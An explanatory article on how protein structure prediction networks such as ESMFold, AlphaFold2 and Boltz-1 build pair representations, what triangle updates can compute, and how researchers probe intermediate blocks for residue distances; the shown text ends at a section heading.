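# Probing pair representations and triangle updates in protein structure prediction networks

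## Proteins, folding networks and the pair representation

Protein structure prediction networks are neural networks that predict the positions of a protein's atoms in space from its amino-acid sequence. The best known is AlphaFold2, which DeepMind entered in the 2020 round of CASP, a blind test of prediction methods held every two years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans et al., 2021) reports that its median backbone error in that round was 0.96 ångströms (Å), compared with 2.8 Å for the next best method. For scale, a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide.

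Before predicting coordinates from a sequence, AlphaFold2 and most of its successors build up two arrays of numbers. The *single representation*, s, has one vector for each residue (an amino acid in a protein chain). The *pair representation*, z, has one vector for every ordered pair of residues, and researchers have found most of the information about the protein's geometry there.

A table of distances can describe a real object only if every three points obey the triangle inequality, meaning that no side of a triangle is longer than the other two together. Jumper and colleagues therefore designed *triangle updates* for the pair representation, which change the vector for residues i and j according to the vectors that link i and j to a third residue k. This reasoning is plausible, but it doesn't show what the trained network does. Most of the direct evidence dates from October 2025 onward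 and concerns what geometry the pair vectors contain, whether the network relies on that geometry, and whether the triangle updates make it consistent.

### Residues, distances and folds

Proteins use 20 standard types of amino acid. Every residue has the same few backbone atoms, including a central carbon called C-alpha (Cα). It also has a side chain, which differs from type to type. The side chains of lysine and arginine are positively charged, and those of aspartate and glutamate are negatively charged. Since each residue has exactly one Cα, the distance between two residues usually means the distance between their Cα atoms.

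A protein of L residues thus has an L × L table of distances, its *distance map*. The map determines the chain's path in space except for handedness, because a structure and its mirror image have the same distances. Two residues are in *contact* when they are closer than a threshold. *Two Stages of Folding* (Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) uses 8 Å between Cα atoms, a common choice.

Locally, chains fold into a few recurring shapes. In an *alpha helix*, the chain coils, and hydrogen bonds link each residue to the one four places further along. A *beta strand* is a nearly straight stretch that lies beside another strand and is hydrogen-bonded to it. Paired strands are *parallel* if they run in the same direction and *antiparallel* if they run in opposite directions. A *beta hairpin* is two antiparallel strands joined by a short loop. Lu and colleagues chose hairpins and helices for their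 experiments because they are among the simplest motifs that require coordination between residues far apart in the sequence.

Each of these shapes produces a pattern on the distance map. A helix appears as a band of short distances next to the diagonal. In an antiparallel pairing, i increases as j decreases, so the contacts form a line perpendicular to the diagonal, while in a parallel pairing i and j increase together and the line runs parallel to it. A helix rises about 1.5 Å per residue, so the ends of a 16-residue helix are about 22 Å apart. If the same 16 residues form a hairpin, the ends are only about 5.5 Å apart, the typical Cα spacing across antiparallel strands.

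### One protein through ESMFold

We will follow a protein of 100 residues through ESMFold, the network whose internals have been studied the most. ESMFold has three parts: a language model, a trunk and a structure module.

The language model, ESM-2, has 3 billion parameters and learned from 250 million protein sequences. According to Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of AI Protein Folding in ESMFold*, it turns each residue into a vector of 2,560 numbers that reflects the residue's surroundings in the sequence. Meta, the company that built ESMFold, keeps the weights of ESM-2 frozen in its code. ESMFold takes a learned weighted average over the layers of ESM-2. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026) report in *Structure, Not Sequence* that the last layer has a weight of 0.90 in this average. ESMFold then passes the average through a small network that shrinks it to 1,024 numbers per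 residue, and adds a vector for the amino-acid type. The result is the starting single representation, 100 vectors of 1,024 numbers.

The pair representation has 100 × 100 vectors of 128 numbers, more than twelve times as many numbers as the single representation. The code fills them with zeros unless an option to feed in ESM-2's attention maps is on. The trunk then adds a learned vector that depends only on how far apart the two residues are in the sequence. Meta's trunk code clips this separation at 32 in either direction, so on the first pass the array contains at most 65 different vectors and no information about which amino acids the residues are. For example, residues 40 places apart get the same vector as residues 90 places apart.

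Even so, the starting array contains some distance information. Consecutive Cα atoms sit about 3.8 Å apart, so residues close together in the sequence must also be close in space. A *probe* is a small model that researchers train to predict a known property from a network's internal vectors, and Lu and colleagues note that a distance probe can use sequence position even at block 0. Probe results from deeper in the trunk have to be compared with this baseline.

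The trunk has 48 blocks of the same design, each with its own weights. A block first updates the single representation. Self-attention adds a weighted mixture of information from the other residues to each residue's vector, and a small feed-forward network then processes each vector separately. Next, the block updates the pair representation. It adds information from the single representation, applies the triangle updates, and runs a feed-forward network on each pair vector separately. Each step adds its result to the existing vector, so a pair vector at any depth is the starting vector plus the sum of all earlier updates.

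The structure module, whose design comes from AlphaFold2, turns the final arrays into coordinates. It treats each residue as a small rigid body, places all of them at the origin in the same orientation, and moves and rotates them over eight rounds. The pair representation enters the attention calculation in each round, and Jumper and colleagues describe this as the main way the pair representation controls the structure. The module also has to determine handedness, which a distance map does not specify. In AlphaFold2, handedness comes mainly from the training loss on the final coordinates.

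*Recycling* means running the trunk and the structure module again after adding the previous pass's single and pair representations and its predicted distances, sorted into 15 bins, to the original inputs. From the second pass onward, the pair representation therefore contains a predicted distance map before block 0 runs, so probing results for the early blocks depend on the pass they come from.

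### How the two representations exchange information

Two pathways connect the single and pair representations inside an ESMFold block. Lu and colleagues call them *seq2pair* and *pair2seq*.

Seq2pair carries information from residues into pairs. It makes two linear projections of the single representation, u and v, and combines them for each pair by multiplying and subtracting entry by entry:

φᵢⱼ = [ uᵢ ⊙ vⱼ ; uᵢ − vⱼ ], with uᵢ = W₁sᵢ and vⱼ = W₂sⱼ

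The semicolon means that the block places the products and the differences end to end. Another linear map converts the result to 128 numbers, which the block adds to zᵢⱼ. For example, if one entry of u and the matching entry of v both hold a residue's charge, +1 or −1, their product is −1 for opposite charges, which attract, and +1 for like charges, which repel. When the charges are opposite, the difference shows whether i or j is the positive one. A sum of one term for i and one for j could not, on its own, distinguish attraction from repulsion.

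Pair2seq works in the other direction and is much narrower. In ordinary self-attention, the score that decides how much residue i takes from residue j is a scaled dot product between a "query" vector for i and a "key" vector for j. Pair2seq adds to that score a single number, computed from the pair vector:

Aᵢⱼ = ⟨qᵢ, kⱼ⟩ / √d + w · zᵢⱼ

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors. Attention runs in parallel copies called heads, each with its own queries, keys and weights w, so each head gets its own bias from the same pair vector. Meta's code uses 32 heads by default. The 128 numbers in a pair vector therefore affect the single representation only through 32 scalars per block, each of which raises or lowers the attention between two residues. For example, a positive bias for pairs in contact would make residues exchange information mainly with their neighbours in space.

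### The Evoformer and the Pairformer

AlphaFold2 has no language model and takes as its main input a *multiple sequence alignment*, a table with the protein's sequence in the first row and the sequences of evolutionary relatives below it, lined up position by position. If two positions tend to mutate together across the relatives, they are probably close in the structure. The trunk of AlphaFold2, the Evoformer, keeps the whole alignment and refines it over 48 blocks alongside the pair representation. In place of seq2pair, each block takes an outer product of the vectors at two positions and sums it over all the aligned sequences, which helps it pick up these correlated mutations. The pair representation in turn biases attention within each aligned sequence. The online explainer *AlphaFold* gives the vector lengths as 256 for the alignment, 128 for pairs and 384 for the single representation,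 which comes from the alignment's first row and goes to the structure module. Much of the research instead uses OpenFold, an open reimplementation of AlphaFold2 with the same trunk.

AlphaFold3 and the networks modelled on it, such as the open Boltz-1, predict the structures of complexes that may also contain DNA, RNA and small molecules. *Triangle Multiplication Is All You Need for Biomolecular Structure Representations* (Ouyang-Zhang, Murugan and colleagues, 2025) describes the order of operations. First, a shallow four-layer alignment module extracts evolutionary information into the pair representation, and the network then discards the alignment. Next, the main trunk, the Pairformer, refines the single and pair representations. Finally, a diffusion module starts from noisy atom positions and removes the noise step by step, guided by both representations. The output is a sample, so it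 can differ from run to run.

| | ESMFold | AlphaFold2 and OpenFold | Boltz-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary information | Language model | Alignment, present throughout the trunk | Alignment, present only in a first module |
| Main trunk | 48 folding blocks | 48 Evoformer blocks | 48 Pairformer blocks |
| Pair vector at the start | Sequence separation | Features of both residues, plus position | Features of both residues, plus position |
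| Writing into the pair representation | In every block | In every block | In the alignment module only |
| Source of coordinates | Structure module | Structure module | Diffusion module |

Accounts of the starting pair vector differ somewhat. Ouyang-Zhang and colleagues write it as zᵢⱼ = sᵢ + sⱼ plus a position encoding, and describe this as the practice since AlphaFold2. Lu and colleagues say the pair representations of ESMFold, OpenFold and Boltz-1 all start mainly from positional embeddings. That is accurate for ESMFold, but if the first formula applies to OpenFold and Boltz-1, their pair vectors would contain some information about residue type from the start.

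The row on writing into the pair representation matters more for interpreting experiments. Boltz-1 uses seq2pair, or its equivalent, only in the alignment module. Inside the Pairformer, the pair representation still biases attention between residues, but the single representation does not update the pair representation.

### What training already guarantees

These networks learn to predict distances as well as coordinates. In ESMFold, a *distogram head*, a single linear layer, converts each final pair vector into scores for 64 distance bins. Meta's code averages the scores for (i, j) and (j, i), since a distance has no direction. AlphaFold2 has the same kind of head, and its training penalises the network for giving the correct bin a low probability. Pairformer networks also train with a distogram loss.

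If a linear probe recovers distances from the last block's pair vectors, that is unsurprising, because the distogram loss trains the network to put them there. The match need not be perfect, since the head makes the bin scores, rather than the distance itself, a linear function of the pair vector. The loss applies only at the end of the trunk, and no term in it requires block 20 to hold distances in a readable form, so the intermediate blocks are the informative ones to probe. How early distances appear there, and in what form, depends on how the network has learned to organise its computation.

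In the original AlphaFold2 work, Jumper and colleagues froze the trained network and trained a separate structure module to predict a structure from each of the 48 blocks. This gave 192 structures over four passes through the network. After the first few blocks, the structures improved smoothly. For the two domains of the protein LmrP, the correct fold appeared early in the trunk. For Orf8, a protein of the virus that causes COVID-19, the structure went through several rearrangements and needed nearly the full depth. These results are good evidence that the intermediate representations contain structural information, but a newly trained structure module is powerful and may itself do some geometric computation that the trunk had not yet done at that block. A linear probe can do much less of this computation.

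Most results on these networks use one of five measures. R-squared (R²) is the share of the variation in a quantity, such as distance, that a probe's predictions account for, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. AUROC, or ROC-AUC, is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen positive case, such as a contact, above a randomly chosen negative one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. TM-score measures how well two whole structures match after the best superposition, on a scale up to 1. lDDT measures how well a prediction preserves the distances between nearby atoms in the true structure, without superposition. pLDDT is the network's own estimate of its lDDT at each residue, usually on a scale from 0 to 100.

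### Present, used, produced

If a probe can read the distance between residues 10 and 60 from their pair vector at block 20, the vector contains that information. Later parts of the network may not use it, however, because a property can be readable as a by-product of something else. To find out whether the network uses the information, researchers have to intervene by changing the vector in the direction that corresponds to distance and checking whether the two residues move in the predicted structure.

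A successful intervention doesn't show which component *produced* the information, because seq2pair, triangle multiplication, triangle attention and the feed-forward network all add to the same vector. Separating their contributions requires removing or altering one of them and checking what information is lost, and the result depends on how this is done. Disabling a component in a trained network tests what that network relies on, while training a new network without the component tests whether the same accuracy can be reached another way. Good accuracy after retraining is therefore weak evidence about the component's role in the original network.

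The architecture also limits which components could have produced a given piece of geometry. The feed-forward network processes one pair at a time, so it cannot bring in information from other pairs. In Boltz-1's Pairformer, where the single representation never writes back to the pair representation, only the triangle updates can move information between pairs within a pass. ESMFold and OpenFold also have an indirect route. A pair vector can bias attention, which can change the residue vectors (or, in OpenFold, the alignment), and the next write into the pair representation can carry that change to other pairs. In those two networks, consistency between distances could in principle arise partly by this route, without the triangle updates.

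## What triangle updates compute and what they could guarantee

Pair vectors influence one another directly through two operations on residue triplets, *triangle multiplication* and *triangle attention*. Jumper and colleagues motivate both with the triangle inequality, which they name as one of "many constraints" on a pairwise description of a 3D structure, and they call the reasoning behind the design an intuition.

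The need to save compute also shaped the design. Jumper and colleagues started with triangle attention and developed triangle multiplication "originally as a more symmetric and cheaper replacement for the attention". They kept both because the combination was more accurate than either one alone. Their supplement specifies four algorithms, which each Evoformer block runs in this order: multiplication over "outgoing" edges, multiplication over "incoming" edges, attention around the "starting" node, and attention around the "ending" node.

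### Triangle multiplication

The names come from picturing the pair representation as arrows between residues, with the vector zᵢⱼ attached to the arrow from i to j. *The Annotated AlphaFold2* (Hayduk, 2026) gives runnable code for all four algorithms, and the formulas below follow that code.

The update begins by normalising every pair vector. LayerNorm shifts and rescales the 128 numbers so that they have mean 0 and variance 1, then applies a learned scale and offset to each:

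z̃ᵢⱼ = LayerNorm(zᵢⱼ)

Next, it computes two new vectors for every pair, a and b:

aᵢⱼ = σ(Gₐ z̃ᵢⱼ) ⊙ (Pₐ z̃ᵢⱼ)

bᵢⱼ = σ(G_b z̃ᵢⱼ) ⊙ (P_b z̃ᵢⱼ)

The G's and P's are learned linear maps, each with a constant offset. The sigmoid σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so the factor in front acts as a gate that can pass or block each entry of the projection.

The third step combines pairs. For the outgoing version, it multiplies the vector on the arrow from i to k by the vector on the arrow from j to k, entry by entry, and adds up the products over every residue k in the protein. The incoming version uses the arrows from k to i and from k to j:

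outgoing: tᵢⱼ = Σₖ aᵢₖ ⊙ bⱼₖ

incoming: tᵢⱼ = Σₖ aₖᵢ ⊙ bₖⱼ

Finally, the update normalises the sum, maps it linearly to 128 numbers, multiplies by another gate and adds the result to the original vector:

zᵢⱼ ← zᵢⱼ + σ(Gₒ z̃ᵢⱼ) ⊙ Pₒ LayerNorm(tᵢⱼ)

The outgoing and incoming versions have separate weights. The outgoing version runs first and changes the vectors that the incoming version works on. NVIDIA's *triangle_multiplicative_update*, a library function for running this operation quickly, groups the calculation into input normalisation and gating, the triangular projection, and output normalisation and gating. Of these, only the triangular projection moves information between pairs.

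For each entry of the vectors, the sum over k is an ordinary matrix product. Suppose A is the L × L table of that entry's values in a, and B is the corresponding table for b. The outgoing version computes ABᵀ, and the incoming version computes AᵀB. Graphics processors are very good at matrix products, but the work still grows with the cube of the protein's length. With 128 entries per vector, a protein of 100 residues takes 128 million multiplications per update. For 256 residues, Hayduk gives a figure of about 2 billion.

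### Triangle attention

Triangle attention replaces the plain sum with a weighted average. In the starting-node version, the pair (i, j) takes information from all the pairs (i, k) that start at the same residue. Each head computes a query q, a key κ, a value v and a single number β from every normalised pair vector, and then

αᵢⱼₖ = softmaxₖ( ⟨qᵢⱼ, κᵢₖ⟩ / √d + βⱼₖ )

oᵢⱼ = gᵢⱼ ⊙ Σₖ αᵢⱼₖ vᵢₖ

Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1 over k, d is the length of the query and key vectors, and gᵢⱼ is a sigmoid gate. A linear map combines the heads, and the block adds the result to zᵢⱼ. The ending-node version takes keys and values from the pairs (k, j), which also end at residue j, and uses the bias βₖᵢ.

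Without β, this would be axial attention, a standard method that runs attention along one row or column of an array at a time. Jumper and colleagues added this bias to include the "missing edge" of the triangle. That edge's vector supplies only one number per head, as in pair2seq, while the content comes entirely from the pair (i, k). In triangle multiplication, both edges contribute full vectors.

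The narrow role could still be useful. Suppose βⱼₖ is large when j and k are close, and vᵢₖ encodes the distance from i to k. The output for (i, j) is then an average of the distances from i to the residues near j, which is a reasonable estimate of the distance from i to j.

Triangle attention also scales cubically with protein length, with a million scores per head for a protein of 100 residues. In practice, it is slower than triangle multiplication. Ouyang-Zhang and colleagues explain that it needs a separate attention computation for each of the L rows, whereas triangle multiplication reduces to matrix products.

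### Two things the sum over k could compute

The following constructions are illustrations of capacity. They show that suitable weights exist, and are not findings about the weights that training produces.

The simpler one counts shared neighbours. If an entry of a and the matching entry of b are both 1 for pairs within 8 Å and 0 for all others, each product is 1 only when k is in contact with both i and j, so the sum is the number of residues in contact with both. By the triangle inequality, a single shared neighbour means that i and j are at most 16 Å apart, and many shared neighbours suggest that they are much closer. Hayduk explains the update in roughly this way, saying that if k is in contact with both i and j, then i and j are likely to be in contact. This is a tendency at best, since a beta strand advances by about 3.3 Å per residue, which puts residues 10 and 14 each about 6.6 Å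 from residue 12 but about 13 Å from each other, too far apart to be in contact.

The second construction works with distances directly. Suppose the pair vectors currently put i and j 12 Å apart, i and k 4 Å apart, and j and k 5 Å apart. These numbers are inconsistent, because going from i to j through k takes only 9 Å. Now let a and b carry exp(−d), where d is the distance of the pair. Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so the term for k is

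e⁻⁴ · e⁻⁵ = e⁻⁹

The sum also includes the cases where k is i or j itself. A residue is at distance 0 from itself, so each of these terms is e⁻¹², which stands for the direct route. If no other residue is nearby, the negative logarithm of the total is

−ln(e⁻⁹ + 2e⁻¹²) ≈ 8.9

The shortest route contributes the largest term, which dominates the sum, so the result is close to the length of the shortest route from i to j with at most one stop. A later layer could compare 8.9 with the stored distance of 12 and lower the stored value.

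The gated projections are well suited to approximating these exponentials. If the distance d can be read linearly from the normalised pair vector, the gate can compute σ(−d) = 1/(1 + eᵈ), which is almost the same as e⁻ᵈ beyond a few ångströms. If the projection is set to a constant 1, the gated output equals the gate value. Using these values instead of exact exponentials gives 8.98 in the example.

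The estimate comes out too short when many routes have similar lengths, because their terms add up. A hundred routes of 9 Å each would give 4.4 Å. Using exp(−5d) and dividing the logarithm by 5 cuts this error to less than 1 Å. But the terms are then as small as e⁻⁴⁵, and rounding would erase them once LayerNorm combined them with entries of ordinary size. The network would also have to approximate the logarithm in a later feed-forward layer.

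Each ideal round doubles the number of steps a route can have, so seven rounds cover every possible route through 100 residues. The trunk of ESMFold contains 96 triangle multiplications, so depth is not much of an obstacle. A table of shortest-route lengths always satisfies the triangle inequality, because the shortest route from i to j can be no longer than any route that goes through k.

A table that satisfies the triangle inequality can still be wrong. The inequality shows that distances of 12, 4 and 5 cannot all be right, but not which are wrong, and the shortest-route calculation always shortens the long side. If the true distances were 12, 7 and 8, it would change the one correct distance to 9 and leave the two errors unchanged. The resulting triangle would be consistent, but all three sides would be wrong. Fewer triangle violations therefore do not necessarily mean more accurate distances.

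### Why the design guarantees nothing

The formulas don't specify what a and b represent. Training could make them encode distances, or equally charges, strand directions or anything else for which it helps to combine two pairs through a third. If the output map Pₒ were zero, the update would have no effect.

Training doesn't penalise inconsistent triangles either. The losses that Jumper and colleagues list compare predicted atom positions with the true ones, score the distogram and side chains, and measure how well the network fills in hidden parts of the alignment and estimates its own accuracy. Fine-tuning adds a "structural violation" loss, but it applies to the geometry of the predicted atoms, such as the bonds that join neighbouring residues, and not to triangles in the pair representation.

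The distogram loss does push towards consistency indirectly. True distances satisfy the triangle inequality, so a network that predicted every distance perfectly would have no violations, whatever operations it used. However, the loss scores each pair separately, and an uncertain network can do well on it while its most likely distances conflict. Consider a protein with three possible shapes:

| Probability of shape | i to j | i to k | j to k |
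|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 12 Å | 7 Å | 7 Å |
| 30% | 8 Å | 4 Å | 5 Å |
| 30% | 6 Å | 4 Å | 5 Å |

Every row is a valid triangle, but the most likely distances for each pair taken separately are 12, 4 and 5, the same inconsistent triangle as before. The mean distances are 9.0, 5.2 and 5.8, which satisfy the triangle inequality, as the means of consistent distances always do. The number of violations a researcher finds can therefore depend on how they turn each distribution into a single number.

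A triangle update can also leave an inconsistent distance in place, because it adds to the existing vector and removes the inconsistency only if the addition happens to cancel it. The feed-forward network that follows can then change one distance without adjusting the others. Nothing requires zᵢⱼ and zⱼᵢ to agree on the distance either.

The output format guarantees consistency in these networks. Both the structure module and AlphaFold3's diffusion module produce points in space, and distances measured between such points automatically satisfy every geometric constraint. A valid predicted structure is therefore no evidence that the pair vectors behind it were consistent.

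### Consistent triangles are not enough

A table of distances can satisfy every triangle inequality and still not describe a possible structure. For example, a table might put three points 2 units from each other and a fourth point 1 unit from all three. The triangles have sides 2, 2, 2 or 1, 1, 2, so none violates the inequality. But a point 1 unit from each of two points that are 2 units apart must be their midpoint, and the fourth point can't be the midpoint of all three pairs at once. In real space, a point equally far from all three must be at least 1.155 units from each.

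The *Gram matrix* detects the problem. If we place the centre at the origin and write vₚ for the position of point p, the entries of this matrix are the dot products ⟨vₚ, v_q⟩. They can be calculated from distances alone:

G_pq = (d₀ₚ² + d₀q² − d_pq²) / 2

In the example, the diagonal entries are 1 and the others are (1 + 1 − 4)/2 = −1:

| | Point 1 | Point 2 | Point 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
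| Point 2 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Point 3 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

The eigenvalues are 2, 2 and −1, but for real points none can be negative. The nine entries should also add up to the squared length of v₁ + v₂ + v₃, which can't be negative, but here they add up to −3.

A table of distances comes from points in a space of some dimension exactly when its Gram matrix has no negative eigenvalues, and the number of positive eigenvalues is the smallest dimension that can hold the points. For a protein, that number is at most three. Five points that are all the same distance apart satisfy every triangle inequality and give no negative eigenvalues, but they give four positive ones, so they need four dimensions.

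*Classical multidimensional scaling* (MDS) uses the same matrix to recover coordinates. Khire, Manikandan and colleagues (2026), in *Match and Correct*, apply it to distances that they decode from OpenFold. They square all the distances, giving a matrix D⁽²⁾, and compute

B = −½ J D⁽²⁾ J

where multiplying by J on both sides subtracts the row and column means and adds back the overall mean. B is a Gram matrix with the origin at the centre of mass of the points. MDS keeps the three largest positive eigenvalues, Λ₃, with their eigenvectors, Q₃, and takes Q₃Λ₃^½ as the coordinates. Since distances don't determine handedness, Khire and colleagues compare both the result and its mirror image with the reference structure.

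MDS always returns a set of points, as they warn, because it discards whatever doesn't fit. On the impossible example, the eigenvalues of B are 2, 2, 0 and −0.25. (The negative one differs from −1 because the origin has moved.) MDS drops the negative eigenvalue and returns a valid flat figure, in which the centre is 1.155 units from each of the other points instead of 1. A realistic-looking reconstruction therefore doesn't show that the distances were consistent.

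Khire and colleagues report two checks for this reason. The first is the share of the sum of the positive eigenvalues that comes from the largest three. The five equidistant points score 75%, but the impossible centre scores 100% because the measure leaves out negative eigenvalues. The second, stress, compares the reconstructed distances with the original ones. It is about 7% for the impossible centre, which reveals the conflict.

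A stack of triangle updates could in principle represent the constraints that no single triangle reveals. If a and b both carry the entries of a Gram matrix G, the sum over k gives the entries of G². Further rounds give higher powers, and the powers of a matrix determine its eigenvalues. A trained network may not use this capacity.

### What theorems say about triplet operations

Formal results on operations of this type mostly use the *Weisfeiler-Leman* (WL) tests, a series of procedures for telling graphs apart. The basic test, 1-WL, gives every node a colour and repeatedly recolours it according to the colours of its neighbours. If two graphs end up with different collections of colours, they are different. Many graph neural networks can distinguish no more graphs than 1-WL can. For example, 1-WL cannot distinguish a ring of six nodes from a pair of separate triangles, because every node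 in both graphs has two identically coloured neighbours.

A stronger test colours pairs of nodes. The new colour of (i, j) depends on its old colour and on the collection of colour pairs for (i, l) and (l, j), for every third node l. This rule has the same form as a triangle update. The test separates the ring from the triangles in one round, because linked nodes share a neighbour in the triangles but not in the ring. It is as powerful as 3-WL in the usual ranking.

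*Towards Principled Graph Transformers* (Müller, Kusuma and colleagues, 2024) proves that a network called the Edge Transformer has exactly this power. The Edge Transformer also keeps a vector for every pair and updates it by "triangular attention". This takes time proportional to the cube of the number of nodes, while earlier transformers with the same proven power needed time proportional to the sixth power. By a related theorem, two pairs have the same vector after t layers if and only if they satisfy the same logical statements that use at most three variables, may include counting, and are nested up to depth t. One such statement is "some residue k is in contact with both i and j". Statements can reuse variables, so they can also describe longer chains of contacts.

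Keeping a vector for each pair is not enough on its own. *On the Theoretical Expressive Power and the Design Space* (2024) proves that plain higher-order graph transformers, which let every tuple of nodes attend to every other, are strictly weaker than the corresponding WL test unless they receive extra input. Fully dense attention adds no information about how the graph is connected beyond what the starting features contain. The important part of a triangle update is its restriction to pairs that share a residue.

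The theorem by Müller and colleagues holds for graphs of one fixed size at a time, and it covers a different operation from those in AlphaFold2. The Edge Transformer multiplies the vectors on both edges to form its values, then applies attention weights to them. In AlphaFold2, triangle multiplication uses products without attention weights, while triangle attention uses attention weights without products. The upper limit probably applies to both, since their outputs depend only on zᵢⱼ and the collection of third-residue pairs. Showing that they reach the limit would need a separate proof.

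A more serious reservation is that telling graphs apart is hardly what makes protein folding difficult. WL tests fail on graphs with a lot of symmetry, but residues in a chain have an order, and the pair vectors contain their relative positions from the start, which is enough to distinguish the residues. The more relevant question is how large a network has to be to do a given computation.

In 2023 Clayton Sanford, Daniel Hsu and Matus Telgarsky showed that a single layer of ordinary attention over a sequence can easily detect matching pairs, but must grow roughly in proportion to the length of its input to detect matching triples. In 2025 Alexander Kozachinskiy and colleagues extended the limits to one-layer transformers with unlimited numerical precision, and proved that a three-way mechanism they call Strassen attention can solve such tasks in one layer. It can also compose relations,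 such as working out who is whose grandmother from a list of mothers. *Fast and Simplex* (2025) traces related forms of attention back to 2019, when Clift and colleagues used one for logical problems in reinforcement learning.

These are good reasons to expect triplet operations to be efficient for reasoning about triangles. But they don't show that the operations are necessary, because the limits apply to a single layer and folding trunks have dozens. They also don't show what a trained network uses the operations for.

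### Permit, encourage or enforce

The weakest claim about triangle updates is that they *permit* consistency, meaning that some choice of weights would make the stored distances more consistent. The shortest-route construction supports this claim within its numerical limits, and experiments on trained networks add little evidence.

The other extreme is the idea that the updates *enforce* consistency. Hayduk uses that verb in a code comment on the outgoing update, and Blopig's *Architectural highlights of AlphaFold3* says that the updates "ensure a geometrically consistent hypothesis". Read literally, this is false of the architecture, since other weights would produce inconsistent distances. It might still be true of a particular trained network, but a single genuine violation after an update would refute it. Khire and colleagues do find violations in the distances they decode, although probe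 error could account for some of them.

Khire and colleagues write that the designers introduced the updates to *encourage* consistency. This is the version worth testing, and it has two possible meanings. It may mean that networks trained with triangle updates learn more consistent pair vectors than networks trained without them. Testing that requires training both kinds and comparing their violations at equal distance accuracy, because more accurate distances have fewer violations anyway. Or it may mean that the updates improve consistency inside a finished network, in which case violations should fall when an update runs and rise when a researcher disables it. A loss of accuracy after disabling the updates would not show that they encourage consistency, since they could be carrying any kind of information from one pair to another.

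## Reading distances and contacts with probes

Checking whether pair vectors satisfy the triangle inequality requires distances, but each pair vector inside the trunk is a list of 128 numbers. The distogram head converts these vectors into distance estimates only after the last block. For every earlier block, researchers have to train a probe, and how they train it greatly affects the score.

### How a distance probe works

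Lu and colleagues use a linear formula that takes one pair vector at a time:

d̂ᵢⱼ = w · zᵢⱼ + b

Here w is a list of 128 weights and b is a constant. The researcher runs a set of proteins through the frozen network, saves the pair vectors after a given block, and finds the w and b that minimise the squared error against known distances. Other proteins then serve as the test. Each block gets its own probe, since the network may store distance along different directions at different depths. (The weights also supply a direction for steering.)

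The usual score is

R² = 1 − Σ(d − d̂)² / Σ(d − d̄)²

where d̄ is the mean distance. The denominator depends on how widely the distances vary, so the same error can produce very different scores. A typical error of 4 Å gives an R² of 0.67 if the distances have a standard deviation of 7 Å, and 0.91 if they have one of 13 Å. For neighbours in the sequence, which are almost always 3.8 Å apart, R² is close to meaningless. If their distances had a standard deviation of 0.05 Å, a probe with an excellent error of 0.1 Å would score −3. Khire and colleagues therefore report errors in ångströms when they break their results down by distance or sequence separation.

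Researchers must also choose which structure supplies the correct distances. If they use the experimental structure, the network's own mistakes lower the probe's score. Khire and colleagues instead use OpenFold's final predicted structure as the target for every block, so their probes measure how much of the final prediction can be read at each depth. The choice of target may make only a modest difference. Jedryszek, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1's trunk-diffusion boundary*, trained probes to recognise helices from the single representation. Scoring them against Boltz-1's own structures instead of AlphaFold's raised F1, a combination of precision and recall with a maximum of 1, by 0.06 to 0.08. For strands and coils, the AlphaFold structures gave slightly better scores.

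The choice of input vector also matters, since zᵢⱼ and zⱼᵢ may give different distances for the same pair. Lu and colleagues use only zᵢⱼ, while Khire and colleagues join the two into 256 numbers. If one vector gives a distance of 11 Å and the other gives 13 Å, a probe that reads both can predict 12 Å.

Predicting distances for new pairs from the training proteins is much easier than predicting them for new proteins. Residues 60 and 61 are 3.8 Å apart, so by the triangle inequality their distances from residue 10 differ by at most 3.8 Å. Training a probe on the pair (10, 60) therefore gives it nearly the right answer for (10, 61). Splitting the data by protein prevents this, although close relatives can still end up on both sides of the split. Jedryszek and colleagues checked for such relatives and found that only 18 of their 486 proteins had more than 30% sequence identity with a protein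 in the training data.

Long proteins also have far more pairs than short ones. A protein of 400 residues has 79,800 pairs, 16 times as many as one of 100 residues. Khire and colleagues average the squared error within each protein before averaging over proteins, so that long proteins do not dominate the fit.

Recycling, which feeds predicted distances back into the trunk, matters most when probing the early blocks. Khire and colleagues turned it off, so any distance a probe reads at block 5 must come from the inputs and the first few blocks, but the network then runs differently from normal. Lu and colleagues found that ESMFold's predictions for proteins under 100 residues mostly stop changing after one recycle, while those for longer proteins keep changing over several.

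### Distances in OpenFold, block by block

Khire and colleagues drew 154 proteins from CAMEO, a continuous benchmark of newly solved structures, and 400 from ECOD, a database of protein domains. They kept only proteins that OpenFold predicts well, with a TM-score above 0.7 against the experimental structure. Two proteins dropped out because their residue counts did not match, which left 552. After each of the 48 blocks, the researchers trained four kinds of probe:

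| Probe | Training data | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| Shared linear | Four-fifths of the proteins | The remaining proteins |
| Sequence-gated linear | The same, with separate weights for six ranges of sequence separation | The remaining proteins |
| XGBoost, a nonlinear model made of 700 small decision trees | Up to 5,000 pairs from each training protein | All pairs in the remaining proteins |
| Per-protein linear | Four-fifths of the pairs in one protein | The remaining pairs in that protein |

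The shared linear probe had an R² of 0.50 after block 0 and 0.83 after block 18. Its R² was still only 0.84 after block 33, then rose to 0.93 by the end of the trunk. Scores for the per-protein and XGBoost probes started to rise faster or slower at about the same blocks, so the pattern is not specific to one type of probe.

For a protein whose distances have a standard deviation of 8 Å, these R² scores would correspond to typical errors of about 5.7, 3.3, 3.2 and 2.1 Å. An error of 2 Å hardly matters for residues 40 Å apart, but it can change whether a pair counts as a contact. Since most pairs in a protein are far apart, a high R² for distance is only weak evidence about contacts.

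Khire and colleagues also rebuilt structures from the decoded distances by multidimensional scaling and compared them with OpenFold's final prediction. With all four probes, the mean TM-score was above 0.4 in the earliest blocks, above 0.5 by block 9 and above 0.7 by block 18. Two structures that score above 0.5 generally have the same fold, so the pair vectors contain roughly the right fold a fifth of the way through the trunk.

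This agrees with the structures that Jumper and colleagues obtained from the individual blocks of AlphaFold2. Each probe predicts one distance at a time, but multidimensional scaling combines the distances, which improves the score. A protein of 100 residues has 4,950 distances, but 294 numbers are enough to fix the relative positions of its Cα atoms. Independent errors therefore partly cancel, and a reconstruction can have the right fold even when individual distances are several ångströms off.

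### The plateau

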